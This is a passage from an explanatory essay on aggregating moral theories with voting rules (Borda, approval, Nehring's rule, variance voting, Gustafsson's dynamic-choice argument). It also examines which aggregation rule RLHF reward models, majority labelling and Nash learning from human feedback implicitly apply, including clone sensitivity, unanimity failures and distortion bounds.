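A related problem arises when a designer knows only a theory's first choice. Terzopoulou and Endriss analyse several ways of extending the Borda rule to rankings that list only the top options. For example, with four options and only the favourite known, we could give the favourite 3 points and the others nothing, or give each of the others the average of the remaining scores (2, 1 and 0), which is 1 point. These two conventions can produce different winners.

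Elkin proposes approval voting instead, partly for its simplicity. Each theory can approve any number of options, and the winner is the option whose approving theories have the most total credence. If a theory approves every option that has no better alternative, the agency's theory approves the larger hospital and the school but not the smaller hospital, which seems right. No theory approves the wasteful gift, so repaying the friend still wins by 60 to 40.

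Under that interpretation of approval, however, the rule is the same as My Favourite Option. It would have Julia convict an innocent man, because each of her theories approves only its favourite verdict and conviction gets the most approval, at 35%. If each theory approved its top two verdicts, the retrial would win with 100%, but a ranking does not show how many verdicts a theory should approve. Approval voting is therefore most convincing for theories that already separate permissible from impermissible acts. For theories that only rank acts, the designer has to choose the cutoff, and that choice may change the result.

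### Ignoring options that nobody favours

A more direct fix would be to delete dominated options before calculating Borda scores. This removes the wasteful gift, and it preserves Updating Consistency as long as no theory's credence rises from or falls to zero, because the set of dominated options then stays the same. But if the decision-maker has even 0.001% credence in a theory that ranks burning a pound above giving it away, the wasteful gift is no longer dominated and affects the scores as much as it did before the fix.

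Nehring avoids this sudden change by weighting the comparisons. The ordinary Borda rule gives equal weight to an option's contest with each rival. Nehring's rule weights each contest by the rival's share of first places:

N(A) = sum of F(X) × P(A, X) over all other options X, plus ½ × F(A)

Here F(X) is the total credence in theories that rank X first. A's score is the probability that a theory drawn at random according to the credences prefers A to the favourite option of a second theory drawn the same way, with a tie counting as half. In the £10 example, repaying the friend scores 54%, the full gift 44% and the wasteful gift 24%. No theory ranks the wasteful gift first, so comparisons with it have no weight. If a theory with 0.001% credence did rank it first, those comparisons would have a weight of only 0.001%.

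Under this rule, as under the Borda rule, Julia should order a retrial and Jason should hire C. Splitting an option into several versions does not change the result if credence is evenly balanced between those versions. These weights are the only ones that are unaffected by dominated options and that, when two groups merge, equal the average of the groups' separate weights, though Nehring does not claim that they are ideal.

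One example is enough to show most of what the rule gives up.

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 51% | A, B, C |
| 24% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, B, A |

B wins with 55.7% to A's 50.5%, although A has a majority of first places and is therefore the Condorcet winner. B and C are next to each other in every ranking, so they are clones in the voting-theory sense, yet removing C makes A win by 51 to 49. More surprisingly, if the 25% theories move B from second place to first, B loses. C then has no first places, so B's large win over C no longer counts. Nehring answers that moving B up should help B only if everything else stays the same, and here the relevant comparisons have changed too.

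Nehring's rule also violates Updating Consistency. Suppose the credences are 1% in A > B > C, 10% in A > C > B, 9% in B > A > C and 80% in C > B > A. C wins easily, and A is just ahead of B, by 22.5% to 22.3%. If the credence in A > B > C rises to 10% and the others shrink proportionally, B overtakes A by 32.8% to 30.9%, even though the theory that gained credence ranks A above B. This happens because the update gives A more first places, which increases the weight of contests against A, and B wins its contest against A. The winner doesn't change, but MacAskill and colleagues' condition covers the whole ordering. That condition was their main reason for preferring the Borda rule to Condorcet extensions.

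For a short list written by hand, the designer is probably better off keeping the ordinary Borda rule, merging exact duplicates and deleting dominated options. The designer can then remove each losing option in turn and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the result depends on the list, and the designer needs a reason to think that the removed option is informative about the others. This check is much less useful when nobody has chosen the options deliberately and most are slight variations on one another. In that case, Nehring's rule and the Condorcet extensions that resist clones are safer, although none of them satisfies Updating Consistency.

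## Which rule does training on human feedback apply?

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the options are model-generated answers that people compare, and many of them differ only slightly. Developers rarely choose a voting rule explicitly. The statistical model and the way of collecting labels that they choose together determine which rule the training applies.

### From comparisons to scores

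In standard RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores the answers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

Q(y, z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r(y) is the score of y. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The developer fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

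This method treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared set of scores. If that were accurate, the choice of rule would hardly matter. The answer with the highest score would beat every other answer by a majority, so according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), RLHF would select the Condorcet winner. The rules can select different answers when people disagree because they want different things.

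### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score independently of the others, the model ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell established this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let w(z) be the share of z among the answers sampled for comparison. The Borda score of y is its average support against a randomly sampled answer, where a comparison of y with itself counts as one half:

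B(y) = sum of w(z) × P(y, z) over all answers z

When the fit is as good as possible, a tiny change to the score of y neither improves nor worsens it. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives:

sum of w(z) × P(y, z) = sum of w(z) × Q(y, z)

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the average support that the learned scores predict for y. The right side depends on y only through its learned score r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. One answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher learned score.

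In 1929, Ernst Zermelo used the equation in the middle of this proof to rate players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The proof does not need that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree. Anderson and co-authors came closest to the modern statement in 2009.

We can apply the theorem to the earlier example in which majority voting selects A, pairwise comparison selects B and the Borda rule selects C. If we treat the credences as shares of people and sample all three answers equally often, the best-fitting scores are about −0.13 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.09 for C.

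| Comparison | Actual support for the first answer | Support predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 49% | 46% |
| A against C | 41% | 44% |
| B against C | 52% | 49% |

The model's predictions match each answer's total support. For example, B gets 51% against A and 52% against C, and the model predicts 54% and 49%. Both pairs add up to 103. But the model gives C a higher score than B, although most people prefer B to C.

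The gap between the two scores is only about 0.05, but the next stage of training can magnify it. In an idealised version of that stage, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 50, the trained model gives C about 94% of the time and B, the answer preferred by a 52% majority, about 6% of the time.

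An answer can lose this way even if more than half of the people think it is best. Maura-Rivero and co-authors give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), in which five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Red has a Borda score of 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model trained on their comparisons favours red. Yet three of the five rank blue first, and blue would have won if green had not been an option.

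Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Red is nobody's last choice, while two people rank blue last, so someone who values compromise may be happy with red. But a developer who treats the scores as estimates of what most people prefer will sometimes be wrong, and more data will not correct the error.

### Majority labels and single labels

Developers can change the rule without changing the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this by reducing each comparison to its majority label, which produces the Copeland rule. In the example, this leaves only three results: B beats A, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer's Borda score is then the number of contests it wins, so B comes first with two, C second with one and A last with none.

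B wins every recorded comparison, so a larger lead for B always fits the data better, and the fitted scores would grow without limit. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing the order.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), by Xiao and co-authors, responds to the criticism that RLHF ignores majorities. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, RLHF ranks any Condorcet winner first if only one evaluator labels each comparison. Under the same condition, it also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, which requires the whole ranking to match the majority preferences whenever these form a ranking.

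The assumption about labelling is plausible, since a second label for an old pair costs as much as a first label for a new one. The result holds because, if each pair has one label, that label is unanimous among the people asked, and the reward model again counts wins.

But these are majorities of the recorded labels, and a single label is weak evidence of what most people think. Suppose three randomly chosen people each label a different one of the three pairs in the example. All three labels match the majority preferences only 16% of the time. C is still slightly more likely than B to win both of its contests, at 28% compared with 27%. A wins both of its contests 20% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time.

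A reward model also learns from many prompts. If a thousand prompts raise the same issue and the model treats them alike, it has about a thousand labels for each kind of comparison, even though each pair was labelled only once. The data then contain the same shares of 51%, 59% and 52%, which again produce the Borda ranking.

The argument is stronger where people largely agree. If 95% of people share the majority view on each of three pairs, single labels match all three majorities 86% of the time. But in such cases the Borda rule and pairwise comparison usually select the same answer. This helps explain why RLHF works well on questions with broad agreement, but it is a much weaker defense of the method on questions that divide people.

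Xiao and co-authors also propose changing the training objective. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes the change as weighting the loss by which answer the majority prefers, which implements the Copeland rule if the reward model is unrestricted. This works for divided questions too, but the developer needs several labels for each pair, or a reliable way to estimate them, to find out which answer the majority prefers.

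### Training without a score

Any method that gives each answer a single score must rank the answers, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed, instead uses a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. These predictions can form a cycle because the model doesn't score each answer separately.

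The developer then treats training as a game between two language models. Each model gives an answer, and its payoff is the predicted share of people who prefer that answer to the opponent's. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself. Training aims for an equilibrium, where no other way of answering would be preferred more than half the time. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, the randomised version of pairwise comparison.

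In the example with three winners, B beats both rivals, so at equilibrium the model always answers B. In the example with colours, it always answers blue. If the voters were split over Jason's three applicants in the same way as his moral views, the model would recommend each applicant some of the time.

These results change when developers include a penalty for drifting, as they do in practice. If A, B and C again start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.02, equivalent to the earlier β of 50, the model at equilibrium gives B about 60% of the time, C 32% and A 7%. The majorities of 51% and 52% are too narrow to overcome the penalty. Nash learning still favours B, the Condorcet winner, while reward learning favours C, but a deployed version would not reliably give B.

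Some researchers reject following the majority so closely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops methods that represent groups in proportion to their size. These methods violate pairwise majority consistency except in a limiting case.

### Paraphrases as clones

The Borda score in the theorem uses weights w(z), where w(z) is answer z's share of the answers sampled for comparison. These weights serve the same purpose as the sizes of options in MacAskill and colleagues' repaired Borda rule, but here the sampling procedure sets them by default.

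In the example with three winners, C's lead over B in Borda score is 0.08 × w(A) − 0.02 × (w(B) + w(C)). C therefore comes first if A makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and B comes first if A makes up less. The ranking of B and C depends on how often the language model writes A, which has the lowest score of the three.

Paraphrases change these shares. If the sample contains A once, C once and B in four different phrasings, A makes up only a sixth of it and B overtakes C. Four phrasings of C and one of B would also make B win, because C's advantage over B comes from comparisons with A, and any extra phrasing of another answer makes A rarer.

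Language models produce this kind of sample naturally because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, their answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one.

Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that reward-learning methods should be robust to approximate clones. If someone adds an answer almost identical to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score and the scores of all other answers should hardly change. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test because it inherits the Borda rule's sensitivity to clones.

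One repair represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space for which it is the nearest candidate, so answers in crowded regions get less weight. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. With a small penalty on large scores, this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's preferences change only gradually as answers change.

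With the repair, a developer no longer has to detect paraphrases. Suppose answers A, B and C lie at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1. A is the nearest answer to every point below 0.3, so its weight is 30% and C comes first. Adding paraphrases of B close to 0.5 splits B's weight among them and leaves A's weight almost unchanged, so C still wins.

Suppose instead that a different measure of similarity places B at 0.25. A is then the nearest answer only to points below 0.175, so its weight falls to 17.5% and B comes first, even though people's preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen representation, measure of distance and reference space. Tarsney's worry about the sizes of options therefore applies here too, because the geometry of a text representation affects which answer a model learns to give.

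Another drawback of the weights is that an incoherent answer unlike all the others may represent a large region and so get a large weight as an opponent in every other answer's comparisons. The method protects against many copies of an answer, but an answer that nobody wants can still determine which of two good ones ranks higher.

Nash learning needs no such weights to handle exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still disturb it. If people prefer one phrasing of an answer to another by as little as 50.1% to 49.9%, the preferred phrasing may take all the probability that the two would otherwise have shared. This seems fairly harmless, because if the lottery was unique before someone added the paraphrase, the total probability of the two phrasings and the chances of the other answers hardly change.

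### When one model scores every answer

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model's score for each answer can be set independently. Real reward models don't meet this assumption because they calculate every score from the same parameters, which also lets them score answers that nobody has compared. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda rule always gives the preferred answer a higher score. Because of the shared parameters, a reward model may not.

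Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this for linear reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Such a model represents each answer as a list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. One way to build a reward model is to take the features from a pretrained language model and learn only the final weights.

We can illustrate their construction with two features, detail and warmth, measured relative to a brief answer. Suppose 60% of people value detail and warmth equally, while the other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

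| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Brief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief, slightly warmer | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.003 |

The two groups rank the first three answers in opposite orders, so each comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores put the medium answer halfway between the other two. Detail is equally spaced across the three answers but warmth isn't, so the model fits best by using detail and ignoring warmth.

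The construction then adds a near-copy of each answer, including the slightly warmer brief answer in the table. The copies are close enough to the originals that they hardly change the learned weights. Everyone prefers the warmer brief answer to the original brief answer, but the model gives the warmer one a lower score because it has less detail. The model also fails pairwise majority consistency, although it could have met that condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the original example, a linear reward can rank all six answers as the majority does, but training does not produce that reward.

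Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any loss function in a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof but say that it can be corrected and the theorem still holds.

The two brief answers are almost identical, so confusing them would do little harm by itself. But a linear model extends the same mistake to larger differences. It would also give a low score to an answer with one unit less detail and two units more warmth than the brief one, even though both groups would clearly prefer that answer. A language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid such answers.

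Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They suspect that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they have not proved it.

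The counterexamples become larger as the reward model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree 2 uses 8 answers, and the one for degree 10 uses 112. We should expect this, since an unrestricted model follows the Borda rule and always respects unanimity. A more flexible model may therefore do better on any particular set of answers, but it can always fail on some larger set.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by comparing the model's capacity to a limited budget. Where people disagree, training penalizes large differences in score because they fit one side's choices very badly, and this keeps the learned weights small. Comparisons that occur often, or between answers with very different features, have the most influence on these weights. A unanimous preference between two similar answers has little influence, so other comparisons can override it.

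They also apply the result to principles. In methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, written principles guide the comparisons, and one can treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. This is close to the original idea of giving moral theories a vote. Unanimity matters more in this setting, because three principles will favor the same answer far more often than a thousand people will. It would be hard to defend a model that gave a higher score to an answer that was less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

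### Can training respect unanimity?

Reducing the comparisons to majority labels does not solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only which answer the majority prefers can reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority, so it may override the unanimous preference when it cannot satisfy every majority at once.

Their alternative, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top, considering the answers in order of their Copeland scores. An answer gets the next place only if some linear reward could put it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The ranking satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can express the majority's ranking.

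This guarantee depends on Ge and colleagues' assumption that a linear reward can represent each person's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the method may otherwise produce no result. The method may also have to solve a number of optimisation problems that grows with the square of the number of answers, which could mean millions of problems for 2,000 answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. The difference between two answers' features is a vector. If the vectors in the comparison data all have the same length and cover all directions evenly, a linear model trained on the data ranks one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it, even for answers that were not in the data. Their proof assumes that people's preferences are linear and that at least two people have different preferences.

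A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, because a representation of text may have hundreds of dimensions and the sampled answers will vary far more in some than in others. Both conditions matter, because Hollender and Kraiczy also show that unanimity can fail when the directions are even but the lengths vary. A developer could give rare directions more weight or collect more comparisons for them, but there are no bounds yet on how much data this would take.

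This repair can still override majority preferences, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of people want one direction and 49% want another, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to follow the first group completely, and a shift of two points would make it follow the second group just as completely. A developer may prefer something in between. Few people would defend overriding a unanimous preference, which is a good reason to treat the two requirements separately.

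Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how closely a linear model can meet both requirements. They first add an individual correction to each answer's score. Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so their method keeps them as small as possible while respecting the unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method drops some majority preferences but keeps every unanimous one. The corrections don't help score new answers, so a second version also penalises the linear part whenever it gets a comparison wrong without them.

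They tested this on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions and their 2,000 statements. They then removed the individual corrections and counted how many preferences the linear part reversed.

| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry model | Second version of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
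| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The first row is the most informative because it shows that reversals of unanimous preferences occur in real data, not only in constructed examples. They are fairly rare, at about one in 45 for the standard method, and the new method avoids most of them. The second row is harder to interpret because the new method is designed to follow majorities, while Bradley–Terry training also responds to their size. Some of the Bradley–Terry reversals may therefore be the kind of compromise that the Borda rule is meant to make.

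Both rows also measure how well the methods reproduce the preferences they were fitted to. With 768 features and only a few comparisons per question, a linear model has a lot of freedom to match the statements in the data. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has ranked, and a method that fits 98% of known preferences could still do worse on new ones. Testing both methods on questions left out of the fitting would show whether the advantage holds for new questions.

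## What is lost by counting rankings and not strength of preference?

Majority voting, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule use only rankings, although many moral theories also imply how much better one option is than another. These magnitudes often have meaning only within the theory, because its scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, as the Celsius scale does. MacAskill and colleagues call this an interval scale.

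| Option | First theory (credence 0.5) | Second theory (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

Suppose two equally weighted theories rank three options in opposite orders, one as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. Every pairwise contest is a tie, and the Borda rule gives all three options the same score. Under majority voting, A and C tie and B gets no votes. None of these rules takes into account that, on each theory, B falls short of the best option by only a tenth of the gap between best and worst.

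Adding up the scores as they stand doesn't work either. C wins 50 to 49.5, but only because of the second theory's arbitrary unit. If we divided all of that theory's scores by ten, B would win.

### An equal say for each theory

One solution is to rescale the theories before adding them up. Range normalisation does this by setting the gap between each theory's best and worst options to 1. In the example, B then scores 0.9 on both theories and 0.9 overall, while A and C each score 0.5 overall. Gustafsson describes this as a variation on a principle the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000.

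Variance voting, the method that MacAskill and colleagues favour for theories of this kind, sets the variance of each theory's scores to the same value:

V(A) = sum over all theories T of C(T) × CWₜ(A) / σ(T)

Here CWₜ(A) is the score that theory T gives to A, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of T's scores, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45, so B gets 2.00 and A and C each get 1.11. A theory that scores all the options equally has a standard deviation of zero, and we can leave it out.

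The argument for variance voting is that equally credible theories should have equal influence on the decision. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, and the further a theory's scores are from being all the same, the more they shift the totals. If we measure that distance as Euclidean distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so dividing by the standard deviation puts every theory at the same distance from indifference.

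This argument depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest single difference instead of the sum of squares, equal say leads to range normalisation, which can disagree with variance voting. Suppose that one theory permits only one of ten options, while another permits five of the other nine. Range normalisation favours whichever theory has more credence. Variance voting favours the stricter theory even if it has only 38% of the credence, because its standard deviation is 0.3 and the other theory's is 0.5. A defender of variance voting could reply that the stricter theory concentrates its influence on one option, while the other spreads its influence over five. But this may not reassure someone who is 62% confident that the option is wrong.

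A more serious objection is that the standard deviation depends on which options are listed. In the following constructed example, B wins with 1.18 to A's 1.10.

| Option | First theory (credence 0.52) | Second theory (credence 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

Listing an option twice can make it lose. If we add an exact copy of B, A wins by 1.20 to 1.16. The copy gives the first theory another score of 0, which reduces the standard deviation of its scores and so magnifies the gap between A and the rest.

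MacAskill and colleagues use the same remedy here as for the Borda rule, a measure that gives each option a size. If B splits into two versions that share its size, the weighted variance stays the same. Gustafsson points out that the measure does not help if the copy is a new option with its own size. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues' book gives no independent reason for the measure and introduces it only because the theory needs it.

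With only two options, both kinds of rescaling remove all information about strength of preference. Each theory has a single gap in value between the options, and rescaling makes these gaps equal across theories, so the more credible theory always wins. Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory relies on this.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 60% (Gustafsson uses a variable instead of a number). She must then choose between going up and going down, and the values of these options depend on what the paper says.

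| What the paper supports | Credences afterwards | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ (chance ½) | T₁ 0.6, T₂ 0.4 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ (chance ½) | T₁ 0.4, T₂ 0.6 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she follows whichever theory the paper supports. T₁ and T₂ both favour up by 5 to 4, so she goes up in either case.

The whole plan can also be evaluated before she reads the paper. There is a 50% chance that the paper will support T₁, and if it does, she will be 60% confident in T₁. The chance that the paper supports T₁ and T₁ is true is therefore 30%. Since T₁ has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that the paper supports T₁ if T₁ is true is 30/50, or 60%. On T₁, always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The figures for T₂ are the same by symmetry.

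| Plan | Expected value on T₁ | Expected value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always down | 4 | 4 |
| Up only if the paper supports T₁ | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Up only if the paper supports T₂ | 2.8 | 4.6 |

She can be certain in advance that always going up is worse in expectation than always going down, whichever theory is true. This calculation doesn't compare T₁'s units with T₂'s, because each column uses only one theory. The same result holds whenever the paper leaves her less than 75% confident in the theory it supports.

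My Favourite Option leads to the same plan, since up is 60% likely to be right in both cases. The Borda rule does too, scoring up at +0.2 and down at −0.2 in the version that subtracts the number of better options. Range normalisation and variance voting also select up, by the same 60 to 40. Gustafsson doesn't discuss Condorcet extensions or maximal lotteries, but they follow the majority when there are two options, so the argument applies to them too. Choosing at random doesn't help, because any chance of going up, if it is the same in both cases, lowers the expected value on both theories.

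The problem is not limited to these rules. Without comparisons between theories, we know only that two theories disagree about each choice and that one of them is slightly more credible. Gustafsson finds it hard to see what anyone could then do except follow the more credible theory. In this case, doing so leads to the worse plan.

Gustafsson also gives a version in which a coin toss independent of the paper sets the stakes, since one could object that an example whose stakes depend on the paper's contents is contrived. If the coin lands heads, going up is worth 7 on T₁ and 1 on T₂. If it lands tails, these values are reversed. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. The same rules recommend going up only when going up is better on the newly favoured theory. With credences of 60% and 40%, this plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always going down has an expected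 value of 6.

Another objection is that the calculation should use the plain 50% chance of each outcome, not the 60% chance that the paper supports a theory if that theory is true. This wouldn't save the rules, since always going up would then be worth only 3. Gustafsson also rejects the proposal because it would count against maximising expected choiceworthiness even when theories are comparable. Suppose down is worth 2 on the theory that the paper supports and 6 on the other, with up unchanged, and the paper raises credence to 75%. Going up then has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and going down 3, whichever theory the paper supports. But with the plain 50% chances, always going up would be worth 3 and always going down 4.

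### Can the rules avoid it?

The argument assumes that both theories have magnitudes, because otherwise the plans would have no expected values. It therefore doesn't directly count against using the Borda rule for merely ordinal theories, the use MacAskill and colleagues recommend. It does count against using the rule when magnitudes are available but not comparable. It is a stronger objection to variance voting, which is designed for those cases.

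One way out is to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. If she applies the Borda rule to the four plans before reading the paper, always going down wins because it comes second on both theories, while each mixed plan comes first on one and last on the other. My Favourite Theory does not recommend always going up either, because neither theory ranks that plan first.

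Gustafsson objects that someone following a resolute version of My Favourite Theory would ignore the new moral evidence, and that there seems to be no reason why the moment when someone made a plan should have special authority later. Under the Borda rule, her choice after reading the paper would also depend on what she could have done if the paper had supported the other theory, although that option is no longer available. The objection about special authority has less force for a developer who has to fix a policy before an AI system faces any particular case, but even a developer would have to decide what to do with the old plan when a new moral argument appears.

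Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the exchange rate between the theories stays the same, even if that rate is lopsided. Suppose one unit on T₁ always counts as much as ten units on T₂. She then goes up if the paper supports T₁ and down if it supports T₂. This plan is bad on T₂, but it is the best plan on T₁, so no other plan is better on both theories.

Variance voting fails because it resets the exchange rate between theories at every choice. When the paper supports T₁, T₁ has a gap of 1 and T₂ a gap of 3, so rescaling makes one unit on T₁ worth three on T₂. When the paper supports T₂, rescaling makes one unit on T₂ worth three on T₁. In both cases, the larger stake is shrunk until it counts no more than the smaller one.

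MacAskill and colleagues can keep the exchange rate fixed by calculating the variance over all possible options instead of the available ones. Some theories set no upper or lower limit on possible value, so MacAskill and colleagues need the measure of option sizes to get a finite variance. They propose basing the sizes on the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that such priors should affect what she ought to do now. A fixed list of reference options, as suggested earlier for the Borda rule, would also keep the exchange rate stable, but it raises the same question of how to choose them.

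Gustafsson doubts that any exchange rate can avoid arbitrariness. Even if all theories measure value on one universal scale, there could be two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice but differ in that one assigns twice as much value to everything. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour either version, so any division of credence between them seems arbitrary, and that division affects how utilitarianism fares against its rivals. He nevertheless concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach, because an arbitrary but fixed exchange rate at least guarantees that no available plan is better than the chosen one on every theory. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories.

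### Why comparisons do not reveal average welfare

When the voters are human annotators, they may well have strong and weak preferences, but a comparison records only which answer they chose.

If people always choose the answer they prefer, their choices reveal how they rank the answers but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose three equal groups rank four answers from best to worst as A, B, C, D in the first group, C, B, D, A in the second and D, B, A, C in the third. B is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest Borda score, but the rankings don't show how much people value it. If they value their second choice almost as much as their first, B is an excellent compromise. If they care only about getting their first choice, B is worthless to everyone, while each of the other answers satisfies a third of them.

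Real choices are less predictable, and this provides some information. Someone who is nearly indifferent will choose almost at random, while someone with a strong preference will almost always choose the same way. A common model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately:

chance of choosing y over z = 1 / (1 + e^−η(u(y) − u(z)))

u(y) is the value of y to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η controls how sharply choices depend on differences in value. If η is 5, someone who values y a full point more than z chooses y 99.3% of the time, and someone who values y 0.1 more than z chooses it 62% of the time.

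Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with plenty of data, these percentages generally do not reveal which answer has the highest average value, because the probability does not change linearly with the gap. The following population, with η set to 5, is an example.

| Group | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority with a strong preference | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
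| Majority with a weak preference | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |

Overall, people choose each answer half the time, even though A has an average value of 0.20 and B has 0.08. If we exchange the labels A and B, B becomes two and a half times as valuable as A, but the split is still 50–50. If each person makes only one comparison, we cannot distinguish these two populations even with infinite data.

A minority with strong preferences loses out because the chance that a person chooses their preferred answer rises more slowly as the welfare gap between the answers grows. A gap ten times as large moves that chance only about four times as far from 50%, so strong preferences have less influence per unit of welfare than weak ones.

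### How much welfare can a rule lose?

A rule that can't always identify the best answer may still guarantee a decent result. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the rule can lose up to half of the achievable welfare.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this for different ways of training on human comparisons. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

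D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible answers. For large η, this is about η/2. Their proof extends the example with the strong minority. One special answer is worth 1 to a minority, and the majority gets a tiny value from every answer except that one. The groups' sizes make every comparison a 50–50 split, so the special answer looks like all the others. A rule can do no better than guess, and with a thousand answers it will almost always guess wrong.

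Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this limit, and so does Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards such a lottery. Reward learning does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion can reach about η when η is large. Gölz and colleagues also proved that this distortion never exceeds D(η)², which grows with the square of η, so the exact worst case lies between these two bounds.

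| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing an answer worth a full point more | Best possible guarantee (maximal lotteries) | Upper limit for reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

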